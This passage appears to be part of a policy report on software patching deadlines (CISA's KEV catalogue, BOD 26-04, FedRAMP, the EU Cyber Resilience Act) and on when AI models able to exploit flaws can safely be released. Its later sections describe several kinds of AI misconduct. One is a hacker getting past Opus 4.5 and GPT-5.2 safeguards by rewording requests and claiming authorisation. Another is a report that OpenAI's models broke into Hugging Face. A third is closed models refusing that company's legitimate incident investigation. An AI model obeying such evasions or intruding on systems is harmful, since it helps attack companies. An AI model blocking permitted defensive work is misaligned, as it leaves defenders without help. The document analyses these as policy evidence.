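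*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security-ratings company Bitsight, provides the best comparison of agencies with other organisations. It used scans of internet-facing systems at more than a million organisations and covered about a fifth of the catalogue. Half of the listed flaws were still open 174 days after the scans first detected them, compared with 621 days for flaws outside the catalogue.

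The directive probably explains little of that difference, because nearly all of these organisations were outside the federal government and had no deadline to meet. Some of the difference comes from severity, since nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30% of the others. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity. The rest of the difference is probably the effect of attention, since owners learn about exploited flaws not only from the catalogue but also from vendors, the news and sometimes an attack on their own systems.

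Isolating the order's effect requires comparing federal agencies with other organisations on the same listed flaws. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for other organisations. Across all deadlines and severities, the gap averaged about 15 percentage points. Agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of the critical flaws due within a week.

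Edwards had no comparable data from before the directive, so some of this advantage may predate it. A 2019 order had already required agencies to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days. But some private companies follow CISA's dates voluntarily, which would make the directive look less effective than it is. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) notes that little data exists on what such mandates achieve. The public evidence supports little more than a 15-point gap, subject to these caveats.

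Audits of individual agencies confirm that the deadlines often passed without a fix. In *DOIs Information Systems at Increased Risk Due to Unmitigated Vulnerabilities*, the Interior Department's inspector general counted 9,384 known exploited vulnerabilities past their mandatory deadline. The count excludes everything the department fixed on time, so it is not a compliance rate. A 2025 audit of the Department of Veterans Affairs made 19 recommendations, including better deployment of patches. The department rejected all 19 and disputed many of the findings, MeriTalk reported, although the auditors closed six older recommendations because of improvements.

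In September 2026 hackers broke into the FBI's job site and exposed the personal details of thousands of employees, including medical records and the home addresses of intelligence staff. *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed and removed a contractor who "failed to implement a security patch explicitly issued to secure the platform". The article's sources identified the platform as Oracle's PeopleSoft. Oracle had released fixes for a PeopleSoft weakness in June, the same day Google warned of attacks. Whether a CISA deadline applied to this system is not public. As with Equifax, the official explanation is that one person did not act, which does not explain why nobody checked for three months.

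### Four questions and sixteen answers

The new directive, BOD 26-04, dates from 10 June 2026. In announcing it, CISA (2026) argued that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. The old rules treated nearly every listed flaw as equally urgent. The new ones set the deadline by asking four yes-or-no questions about a flaw and the machine it is on:

- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
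- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the software, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE. Each federal agency must determine which of its own machines outsiders can reach, and a machine whose exposure is unknown counts as exposed, according to the patching company Automox.

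CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations in one table. "Check" means the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in.

| | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted, unexposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
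| Unlisted, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, unexposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and check | 3 days | 3 days and check |

Federal agencies must patch a flaw within three days if it has any three of the four risk factors. With fewer than three, the deadline depends on which factors it has. For a flaw with only one, agencies have 14 days if it is listed in the catalogue, 60 days if it is exposed or automatable, and until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild if it gives an attacker total control.

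Sistany explains that the deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on one of its own machines, whichever comes first. Under the 2021 order, agencies had no deadline until attackers were already using a flaw. Now an agency can have three days to fix a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, if its scanners have found it.

The check for intruders is also new. A patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside, and restarting a machine to install the patch can erase evidence in its memory. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, describes the schedule CISA recommends, starting when a vulnerability is listed. The agency should know within two hours whether it has affected machines. It should spend the rest of the first day saving the evidence, then patching and containing those machines. It should analyze the evidence on the second day and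 report what happened by the end of the third. A check like this might have exposed the first intruders at Equifax, who got in before the company's own patching deadline.

### A web server and an office PC

The strictest rules apply to PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws from October 2026, when they are on a public web server. The flaws are exposed there, attackers were trying to use them, and a successful attack gives control of the server. Those three conditions are enough to require a patch within three days and a check. The requirement doesn't depend on whether attackers can automate the attack, which was uncertain at the time because working exploits were rare.

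Taking the server off the internet extends the agency's deadline from three days to 14 only if the attack cannot be automated. Automox gives an example in which disconnecting a machine always extends the deadline, but CERT/CC's table does not support this.

The actual deadline for PHP2Shell came before the new timelines were mandatory. On 27 October CISA gave agencies until Thursday the 29th, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That was eight days after the fix and 12 days after the earliest reported attack attempts. Even this quick order came 10 days after those attempts, and some delay is hard to avoid when a flaw can be listed only with evidence of exploitation.

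Some Windows kernel flaws, like those that Claude Mythos Preview exploited, give an ordinary user full control of an office PC, which strangers cannot reach from the internet. The fix for such a flaw can wait until the next major upgrade if attackers are not known to be using the flaw and CISA judges the attack impossible to automate because the intruder first needs a way in. If attackers start using the flaw and CISA lists it, the agency has 14 days to patch it. If CISA also decides that attackers can automate the attack, the deadline drops to three days and the agency must run a check.

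The monthly Windows update would probably fix this flaw long before the rules required it. The deferral matters more for software without combined updates. Sistany thinks deferring some flaws is right, since agencies cannot fix everything at once, but objects to how the rules choose them. The rules use exposure, listing and automation to estimate the chance that an outsider will find and use a flaw, and that chance was much lower before AI made flaws easier to find. A deep flaw in an internal system gets the lowest priority, and attackers can read the table to see which flaws agencies may leave until last.

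### Can agencies meet a three-day deadline?

Agencies have to meet the new timelines from 7 December 2026, so there was no compliance record in early December. The older figures are not encouraging. If agencies fix 53.6% of critical flaws within seven days, and every open flaw has the same chance of being fixed on any given day, they fix about 28% within three days. To reach 90% in three days, they would have to work about seven times as fast. This estimate is rough because it uses data from 2023 and only from internet-facing systems.

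CISA says few flaws will fall under the three-day deadline. At one large agency, it found that 1% of flaws were due in three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Some accounts give these figures for the whole government. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because agencies could manage it, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

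Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them today. The 1% figure also predates the autumn's much larger Microsoft releases, and a small share of a fast-growing total can still be a lot of work.

A team with three days to patch a flaw, part of which goes on collecting evidence, has little time to test the patch or install it in stages. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not cover flaws without a patch. The rules partly address these problems. Deferring most flaws should free technicians for the urgent ones, and an agency that would have severe difficulty installing a particular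 patch can contact CISA. A separate directive on unsupported equipment, BOD 26-02, requires the removal of devices that will never get another patch.

The other danger is that agencies will meet the deadline only on paper, because having to fix the vulnerabilities they find gives them a reason to look less. Sistany argues that CISA has largely dealt with this, because it made agencies report automatically to a central dashboard before it set deadlines for fixing what they report. The data comes from scanners, so it shows when an agency scans less. Agencies without automatic reporting have to file reports by hand every two weeks.

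This depends on the scanners, because a flaw they miss, as at Equifax, never reaches the dashboard. An agency can also mislabel a public server as internal, which gives it 60 days instead of three to fix an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives an attacker total control. CISA therefore scans agencies from outside and makes them confirm their internet addresses every quarter. These checks should catch many such errors but would miss an address that nobody remembered to declare.

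### Cloud providers and other contractors

A contractor that runs a system for an agency must follow BOD 26-04 only if its contract requires it. The directive requires agencies to review their contracts, which will take time. Cloud services are moving faster because FedRAMP, the programme that approves them, can change its own rules.

Six days after CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that its new rules on finding and fixing flaws would become mandatory on 7 December 2026, almost six months earlier than planned. Providers that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, which FedRAMP will disclose to every agency. After that date, FedRAMP will revoke their certification. Losing certification is a serious threat to a company that sells cloud services to the government, and a much harsher penalty than agencies faced for missing the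 2021 deadlines.

Most providers had been scanning once a month, which FedRAMP now considers insufficient. With monthly scans, a flaw that becomes public at a random time goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, or five times the shortest deadline.

The new rules are stricter than CISA's in requiring providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise. If agencies made the same assumption, no flaw in CISA's table could wait for the next upgrade. But the rules are looser in that providers who mitigate a flaw, for instance by making it unreachable from the internet, do not always have to fix it fully. Providers can also miss a deadline for a listed flaw if they have valid technical reasons. How much the rules achieve will depend on how readily FedRAMP accepts such reasons. The first revocations cannot come before March.

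### Europe puts the duty on manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies at an earlier step, when the vendor has to write and release a fix. In the example of the hospital and its scan viewer, the Act binds the company that sells the viewer, whereas a US-style order would require the hospital to install the fix.

According to Sistany's September 2026 timetable, the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer whose product has a flaw that attackers are exploiting must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reporting duties also cover products already on the market. The duties to handle and fix flaws take effect on 11 December 2027 and generally cover only products sold from then on, or older ones that the manufacturer substantially changes.

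Until December 2027, the Act requires a manufacturer to report an exploited flaw but not to fix it. If its own engineers find a flaw, rate it and put off fixing it, the manufacturer does not have to report it until somebody exploits it. A compliance specialist suggested to Sistany that manufacturers will fix such flaws sooner to avoid the 24-hour report. Sistany accepts that they have this incentive but thinks it mostly changes which flaws they fix first, since it does not give them more engineers.

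CISA can see what US agencies' scanners find, but no authority receives a comparable record from manufacturers. A European regulator therefore learns about a flaw mainly when the flaw causes harm.

The two approaches would work best together, but few organisations are covered by both. A US agency may benefit from both laws if it buys a product also sold in Europe. A European hospital faces no equivalent of CISA's three-day order, although EU rules require operators of essential services to have a process for handling flaws.

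### Who is left out

Orders to federal agencies do little to change how many systems are patched overall. Suppose agencies run 2% of the systems affected by a flaw, and a deadline raises the share they fix on time from 34.2% to 53.6%. The share fixed on time across all affected systems then rises by about 0.4 percentage points. The 2% is invented, but the direct effect is small with any plausible figure.

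The indirect effect may be larger. Automox expects auditors and insurers to ask private companies about the new deadlines, as they did with the KEV catalogue, and CyberScoop quotes a researcher who sees similar guidance in India and the United Kingdom. But companies are most likely to adopt the deadlines voluntarily if they have security staff, auditors and insurance. Edwards found that organisations with more employees fixed listed flaws faster, and that government bodies as a group, including states and towns, were among the slowest. Many of the water utilities attacked in July 2026 were local government bodies.

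Households have no patching deadlines, and it is hard to see who would enforce them. Neither system covers products their makers have already abandoned, because the European duties to fix vulnerabilities generally do not apply to them retroactively and an order to patch cannot help when no patch exists.

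## What a claim that software is hardened enough would have to show

More time would have brought the fix to only some of the systems in the cases so far. The table sorts the cases by where the fix stopped. It also includes Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes.

| Case | Where the fix stopped | Would more time have cured it? |
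|---|---|---|
| Equifax | At a server missing from the company's records | Only by luck, because the scan had missed it too |
| Heartbleed | With makers of products that contained OpenSSL | Yes, within weeks, unless the maker had closed |
| Log4Shell | Inside products several suppliers away from Log4j | Mostly, though old copies remain after five years |
| Pixel phones | Between Android's public code and the phone's firmware | Yes, while Google supports the phone |
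| Controllers waiting for a shutdown | At the plant | Yes, if engineers use the next shutdown |
| Controllers that obey anyone | Nowhere, because no patch can cure the design | No |
| Routers past end of support | At the manufacturer, which no longer writes fixes | No |
| Firefox | In the queue for the next release | Yes, within days or weeks |
| Windows | On PCs waiting for a rollout or a restart | Yes, usually within weeks |
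| Open-source flaws found by AI | With maintainers who had more reports than time | Only if repairs outpace new reports |
| PHP 8.1 and older | At the end of official support | Only if the owner moves to a newer version |
| GitLab, October 2026 | On customers' own servers | Probably, though more than 1,000 servers still lacked the fix after three weeks |

Time helps when somebody is working on the fix or has scheduled its installation, but it does little for a system that its owner has forgotten or its maker has abandoned. Even when a fix is coming, attackers can use the flaw until it is installed.

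### Found, fixed and installed

Someone who says software has been hardened could mean that AI has found its flaws, that vendors have fixed them, or that the systems in use are running the fixes. The first two can be true while systems in use still lack the fixes.

A vendor can truthfully say it has fixed a flaw while some of its customers are still exposed, as GitLab could have on 12 October 2026. It released a fix for a critical flaw that day, and its own hosted service, GitLab.com, was already running the corrected code (Smith, 2026, *GitLab Fixes CVSS 10 Flaw in CI/CD Regex Engine*). Customers who ran GitLab on their own servers still had to upgrade. *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the flaw affected 12 years of releases. These customers had little time to act, given that a month earlier attackers had started exploiting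 a different critical GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*).

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose AI finds 80% of the serious flaws in a set of products, vendors fix 90% of those, and a typical system has 75% of the fixes installed. The share of flaws removed from that system is

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.54

| What happened to the flaw | Share of all serious flaws |
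|---|---|
| Nobody found it | 20% |
| Somebody found it, but the vendor did not fix it | 8% |
| The vendor fixed it, but the system lacks the fix | 18% |
| The system has the fix | 54% |

Even with all three assumed rates fairly high, nearly half the flaws remain. Finding every flaw would raise the share removed from 54% to about 68%, while installing every fix instead would raise it to 72%. If one system in ten can never be patched, the average share removed across all systems cannot exceed 90%.

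Sistany defines a measure for part of this chain, called remediation coverage:

coverage = flaws fixed / flaws identified

Sistany distinguishes release coverage, the share of known flaws that a vendor fixes before shipping a product, from deployment coverage, the share of published flaws that an organisation has patched on the systems it runs. Release coverage belongs to the second claim and deployment coverage to the third. There are published figures for deployment coverage, such as Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed 26% of KEV flaws, but he knows of none for release coverage.

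A vendor, like a federal agency with a deadline, can improve its figures by searching less for flaws. Sistany therefore wants vendors to state what they scanned and how they scanned it next to every coverage figure. He counts only confirmed findings, and he does not count a flaw as fixed if the vendor has only made it harder to reach.

Coverage does not test the first claim, because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of the share found. Suppose one AI model finds 400 flaws in a program, another finds 300, and 240 are on both lists. The first model found 240 of the second model's 300, or 80%, which suggests that it found about 80% of all the flaws. The true share is probably lower, because two models are likely to miss the same difficult flaws.

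### Why the remaining flaws are worse than average

When vendors have fixed 90% of the known flaws, more than 10% of the danger may remain. Sistany argues that the unfixed flaws are not a random sample. Teams under pressure fix the easiest ones first. The ones that take more work are often mistakes in a system's design, such as one service trusting another when it should not. Everything built on that trust is affected too, which makes the flaw both hard to fix and useful to an attacker.

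Suppose a product has 90 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and each hard flaw is worth five times as much to attackers as an easy one. A vendor that fixes all the easy flaws has 90% coverage but has removed only 64% of the value to attackers (90/140). These numbers are invented, and Sistany concedes that the link between how hard a flaw is to fix and how much it is worth to attackers is loose. For example, a memory error in code that reads files from strangers is usually easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. He also expects better AI repair tools to widen the gap between coverage and value removed, because they will fix the simple flaws first.

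Sistany points out that a company's list of unfixed flaws can be worth more to an attacker than the source code, since the company has already located and confirmed each flaw. An organisation that gathers such lists to support a readiness claim has to protect them well.

### What a 99% patch rate leaves out

Patch rates for individual flaws can also make an installed base look safer than it is. Suppose each system independently has a 99% chance of having each of 100 fixes. Only about 37% of systems would then have all 100 (0.99^100), and the other 63% would be open to at least one known attack.

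The chances are not independent, though. A Windows PC gets hundreds of fixes in one monthly update, so it tends to have all of them or none, and a forgotten server gets none. If there are 100 fixes and each is installed on 99% of systems, then 99% of systems could be fully patched, with the rest lacking every fix, or every system could lack one fix and none would be fully patched. The rate for each fix is therefore not enough to work out how many systems are fully patched.

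Concentrating the gaps in a few machines is better, but those machines are open to 100 different attacks, and one such machine can be enough to get into a network. If an organisation has 200 machines and each has an independent 1% chance of being forgotten, the chance that it has at least one forgotten machine is 87%. Forgotten machines probably cluster in badly run organisations, so the chance would be lower for most organisations, and the worst would have many such machines. A readiness claim therefore needs records of how many fixes each system lacks, grouped by organisation.

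### The evidence a readiness claim needs

The public evidence is incomplete for everything such a claim would have to establish.

| Evidence | What it has to establish | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Population covered | Which systems, owners and countries the claim includes | Mostly records from organisations that already look for flaws |
| Patched share by sector | How many systems in hospitals, water utilities and so on have the fixes | Mostly averages across many sectors |
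| Never-patched share | How many systems will not get a fix before retirement | Counts for a few products |
| Exploit time | How fast the model in question can turn a fix into an attack | Tests on Firefox, Windows, Linux and Android |
| Tested compensating controls | Whether isolation and similar measures hold against the model | Mostly assessments by companies that sell security products |
| Consequences | What happens if attackers reach all the remaining systems | Mostly reports on past incidents |

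The choice of which organisations to measure matters first, because well-run ones supply most of the data. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A company can patch quickly without a written policy, or have one and ignore it, but the figure suggests that data from security companies' customers would be a poor guide to how quickly most businesses patch.

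A claim that software is hardened enough needs to use exploit times from the model that the developer wants to release. An August 2026 review by Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, cites an average of under one day between a flaw's disclosure and its first known use by attackers, taken from a public dashboard called the Zero Day Clock. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, so it cannot show what share of all new fixes a particular model could turn into exploits within a day.

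Compensating controls need a test because many of them fail in practice, for example when a contractor adds a modem that nobody records. Testers could pick sites at random and let the model attack them with the owners' consent. Suppose 10% of a sector's controllers can never get a fix, owners have isolated 80% of those, and the model breaks through the isolation at one site in ten. The share of all the sector's controllers that is still open to attack is

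0.10 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.028

That is 2.8%, far better than 10%, but the figure depends heavily on the test result. If testers try 30 sites and never get in, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, because a 10% rate would produce 30 failed attempts in a row about 4% of the time, so a sector with thousands of sites needs a much larger test.

An estimate has to account for consequences, because the same share of exposed systems can lead to very different harm. If 2.8% of video players remain exposed, some people may lose passwords, while the same share of water controllers could leave whole towns without water pressure on the same day. The estimate also has to allow for shared suppliers, since one contractor may have set up the same weak connection at many sites.

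### What developers have based release on

Developers have not tried to show any of this. In May 2026 Anthropic said it had not released models as capable as Mythos Preview because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It planned a general release after developing "the far stronger safeguards we need". In the same update, it called slow patching a major problem and urged developers and network owners to move faster, but it did not make the release depend on their doing so. It did say it would wait until the patches were in wide use before publishing much more detail about the flaws.

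Later releases followed the same pattern. Aspen Digital recounts that in June the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI reportedly negotiated a limited release of its GPT-5.6 models until a government centre had tested them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August, OpenAI and Anthropic both required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. These conditions concern how the model behaves and who uses it, not how many systems have been patched.

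This approach is reasonable if the safeguards work, since a model that refuses to attack an unpatched router does not add to the danger that router poses. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Anthropic's protected models, though Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's.

Safeguards on closed models did not stop one hacker from using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies, according to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026). In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request and stressed that the work was authorised. Uren's explanation is that legitimate security testing and criminal hacking cannot be told apart without knowing the user's intent.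 Both models date from late 2025, and later safeguards may be better.

### Why safeguards cannot support an open-weight release

A developer can improve the safeguards on a closed model, ban a user, or withdraw the model. It gives up all these options when it releases a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring and user bans require control over access, and that anyone who has the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached the same conclusion when it tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

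When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company accepted it would have no control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were out. Z.ai argued that the release would benefit defenders, and said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but it is much shorter than the 43 days that the typical organisation in Verizon's data takes to finish patching one exploited flaw.

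Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, records about 410,000 downloads in one month. Many are repeat or automated, but there are certainly too many copies to recall.

Without reliable safeguards, a developer has to justify an open-weight release on other grounds. It can argue that the world's systems can withstand attacks that use the model, that attackers gain little from it, or that defenders gain more than attackers do.

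### How much time a restriction gives defenders

Restricting a closed model protects defenders only until somebody releases an open-weight model that can do the same things. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reconstructing a program's code, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this test as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also made little effort to get the best out of the open models,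 so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

More recently, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier, level with models from early 2026 and therefore somewhat behind Mythos Preview. In late September 2026, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues said that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". The two assessments differ partly because Barry uses an overall cyber score, while Fasano and colleagues emphasise whether a model can build a complete exploit without help.

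Z.ai's own scores show that the lag also depends on the skill. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which has 869 exploitation tasks, it solved 130 within six hours, compared with 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.2 solved only 39, and Z.ai says GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 use the same base model, so all of the improvement came from further training. A developer can apparently close much of a gap in cyber skill without building a larger model.

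On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on boards and executives to prepare within months rather than years. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported their warning that AI models would soon make cyber threats move much faster. Z.ai was due to release the GLM-5.3 weights about ten weeks after the call. Moody's median time for a large company to fix an exploited flaw is 87 days, so a company that started on the day of the call would typically still have had the flaw open on the planned release date.

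Uren reads the call as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from attackers. He argues that they must plan for anyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, so they should put less effort into export bans and mandatory safeguards and more into securing government and private systems. Even if he is right that restrictions will eventually fail, a few months' delay still has some value because tightening security takes time.

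### What a model adds if old flaws are already exploitable

Attackers do not need a new AI model to exploit Log4Shell or change the settings on a controller that has no password. Exploits for many old flaws are public, and some flaws need no exploit. One could therefore argue that releasing a model adds little risk to systems that nobody will patch.

Murphy and Stone explain why an exploit can exist without being used against most of the organisations vulnerable to it. They argue that most "trailing-edge organizations", which patch slowly and have few security staff, have escaped serious attacks because they were not worth an attacker's time. Suppose 100,000 organisations have the same unpatched server. An attacker would earn $50,000 from breaking into each of 1,000 of them and $500 from each of the others. If an attack costs $5,000, only the 1,000 are worth attacking. If AI reduces the cost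 to $100, all 100,000 are, even though the flaw and the servers have not changed.

Wider access to the models matters too. The hacker in Uren's account gave them vague, unskilled instructions and let them research targets and write exploits. Investigators easily identified him because he edited his CV on the machine he used for the attacks. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make attackers harder to identify, since an AI agent can work around the clock and lacks a person's recognisable habits. More people will attempt attacks if they are less afraid of arrest.

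Still, the argument about old flaws is partly right, and its strength depends on what attackers already have. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do the job with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on local hardware. A second open-weight model of the same ability gives attackers much less than the first did. But each new developer can make that argument, and the small steps add up. If five successive releases each reduce the cost of an attack by 30%, together they reduce it by 83%.

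### When waiting stops helping

Delay does not protect systems that will never be patched. In the simple model from earlier, in which 10% of systems are never patched, the first seven months of delay protect 69% of all systems, the next seven protect another 16%, and the seven after that only 4%, leaving 11% still exposed after 21 months.

On these numbers, delaying release by several months helps a lot, and delaying it by several years helps only a little more. But the calculation covers only one batch of fixes. AI keeps finding new flaws, and each new fix goes through its own early months when most systems lack it. Some fixes are always at that stage, so a release that waits for everyone to finish patching could be delayed forever.

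The result also assumes that owners use the time only to install patches. They could also replace unsupported devices or take controllers off the internet, which protects systems that cannot be patched. US civilian agencies, for example, have until August 2027 to remove the unsupported edge devices they have identified. A delay tied to such deadlines can shrink the share of systems that are never patched. Otherwise, it mostly helps owners who were going to patch anyway.

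### Whether defenders gain more

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that restricting these models makes everyone less safe. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, he says, so defenders have more to gain from new technology. He would make closed models widely available with monitoring, and he wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models so that the world does not come to depend on Chinese ones.

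An incident in July 2026 supports him. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the company tried to investigate with leading closed models. Aspen Digital recounts that those models' safeguards blocked the company's requests, so it investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware.

Murphy and Stone agree that defenders will benefit, but expect the benefits to be uneven. A large technology company can scan its own code and ship a fix to everyone, but a small organisation gains from that only when it installs the update. AI could also help a small organisation list its machines, including forgotten ones, which might have prevented the Equifax breach. But every network is different, and somebody has to connect the tool, pay for it and act on what it reports. Organisations with too few security staff are the least able to do this.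 Aspen Digital, which also favours giving defenders more access, warns that handing out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal".

Saxe disagrees with Murphy and Stone less than their conclusions suggest. Saxe himself says the outcome depends on who adopts AI and how fast, and his list of things to clean up includes outdated software with known flaws and administration pages open to the internet. It is unclear whether a water utility with one part-time technician will fix these before an attacker with an AI agent finds them, and its poor record with ordinary patches suggests it may not. Such places had been protected because skilled attackers had better targets, so Saxe's claim about those attackers does not cover them either.

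### Lambert reconsiders

In early October 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. He accepted that attacks would have increased, but thought this would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a disaster.

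PHP2Shell and the GitLab flaw then came in a month that some people named "Black October". Lambert returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability without predicting collapse. So far, he wrote, the chaos had mostly affected those who run large digital products, while public infrastructure had stayed up.

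Lambert's original evidence was thin because it covered only a month. Equifax took 76 days to notice that attackers were copying its data, and another 40 to tell the public, so thefts made with GLM-5.3 in September might not have come to light by October. His evidence does count against predictions of immediate collapse. But it doesn't prove readiness, and neither did the mild outcome of Log4Shell, because attackers may not have got round to most of the exposed systems.

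In April he had asked a more useful question in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the first response to Mythos Preview in his newsletter, Interconnects: "What will never get fixed?" He was also reassured by how much hardware such a model would need. He guessed that a model with eight trillion parameters would need around 100 specialised chips, costing about $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many, so in proportion it would need about ten chips, which many more people can afford to rent.

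### A standard short of zero

No amount of evidence can show that every system is safe, so a rule that required such proof would amount to a permanent ban. Security agencies and certifiers already accept some known flaws. CISA lets federal agencies leave some flaws unfixed until the next major upgrade. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, can certify a product with known, unfixed flaws if exploiting them would take more skill and effort than a set level.

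Sistany sees a weakness in such certificates that applies equally to readiness claims. The scores depend partly on how much time and expertise an attack takes, and AI reduces both. Certifiers review a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier. A readiness claim should therefore name the AI model it covers and lapse when a much stronger one appears.

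A workable standard could be stricter for the systems that do the most harm when they fail. For systems such as water treatment and hospital equipment, the developer or a government would have to show that nearly all of them have the fixes, are protected by controls that withstood the model's attacks, or can be run by hand until engineers repair them. For everything else, they could compare the expected damage with and without the release, taking into account how much the model would help defenders and what models attackers already have. Patching data can inform that comparison, but how much extra damage to accept is a political decision, and most of the people harmed would not be the developer's customers.

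Someone other than the developer must also be able to check the evidence, as CISA can with its dashboard for federal agencies. Nobody has such a record for hospitals, small businesses or homes. Building one would take longer than any restriction on an AI model is likely to last, so an early claim would have to rely on random samples.

The standard should be stricter for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them after release. If a closed model proves more dangerous than its tests suggested, the developer can restrict it again. An open-weight model also gets better at attacking after release, as people train it further and improve its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. Aspen Digital describes how the security researcher Niels Provos used a harness to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings with weaker public models. Tests at release therefore measure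 only the minimum that attackers will be able to do with the model, and systems still unpatched at that point will have to withstand attacks that use improved versions of it.
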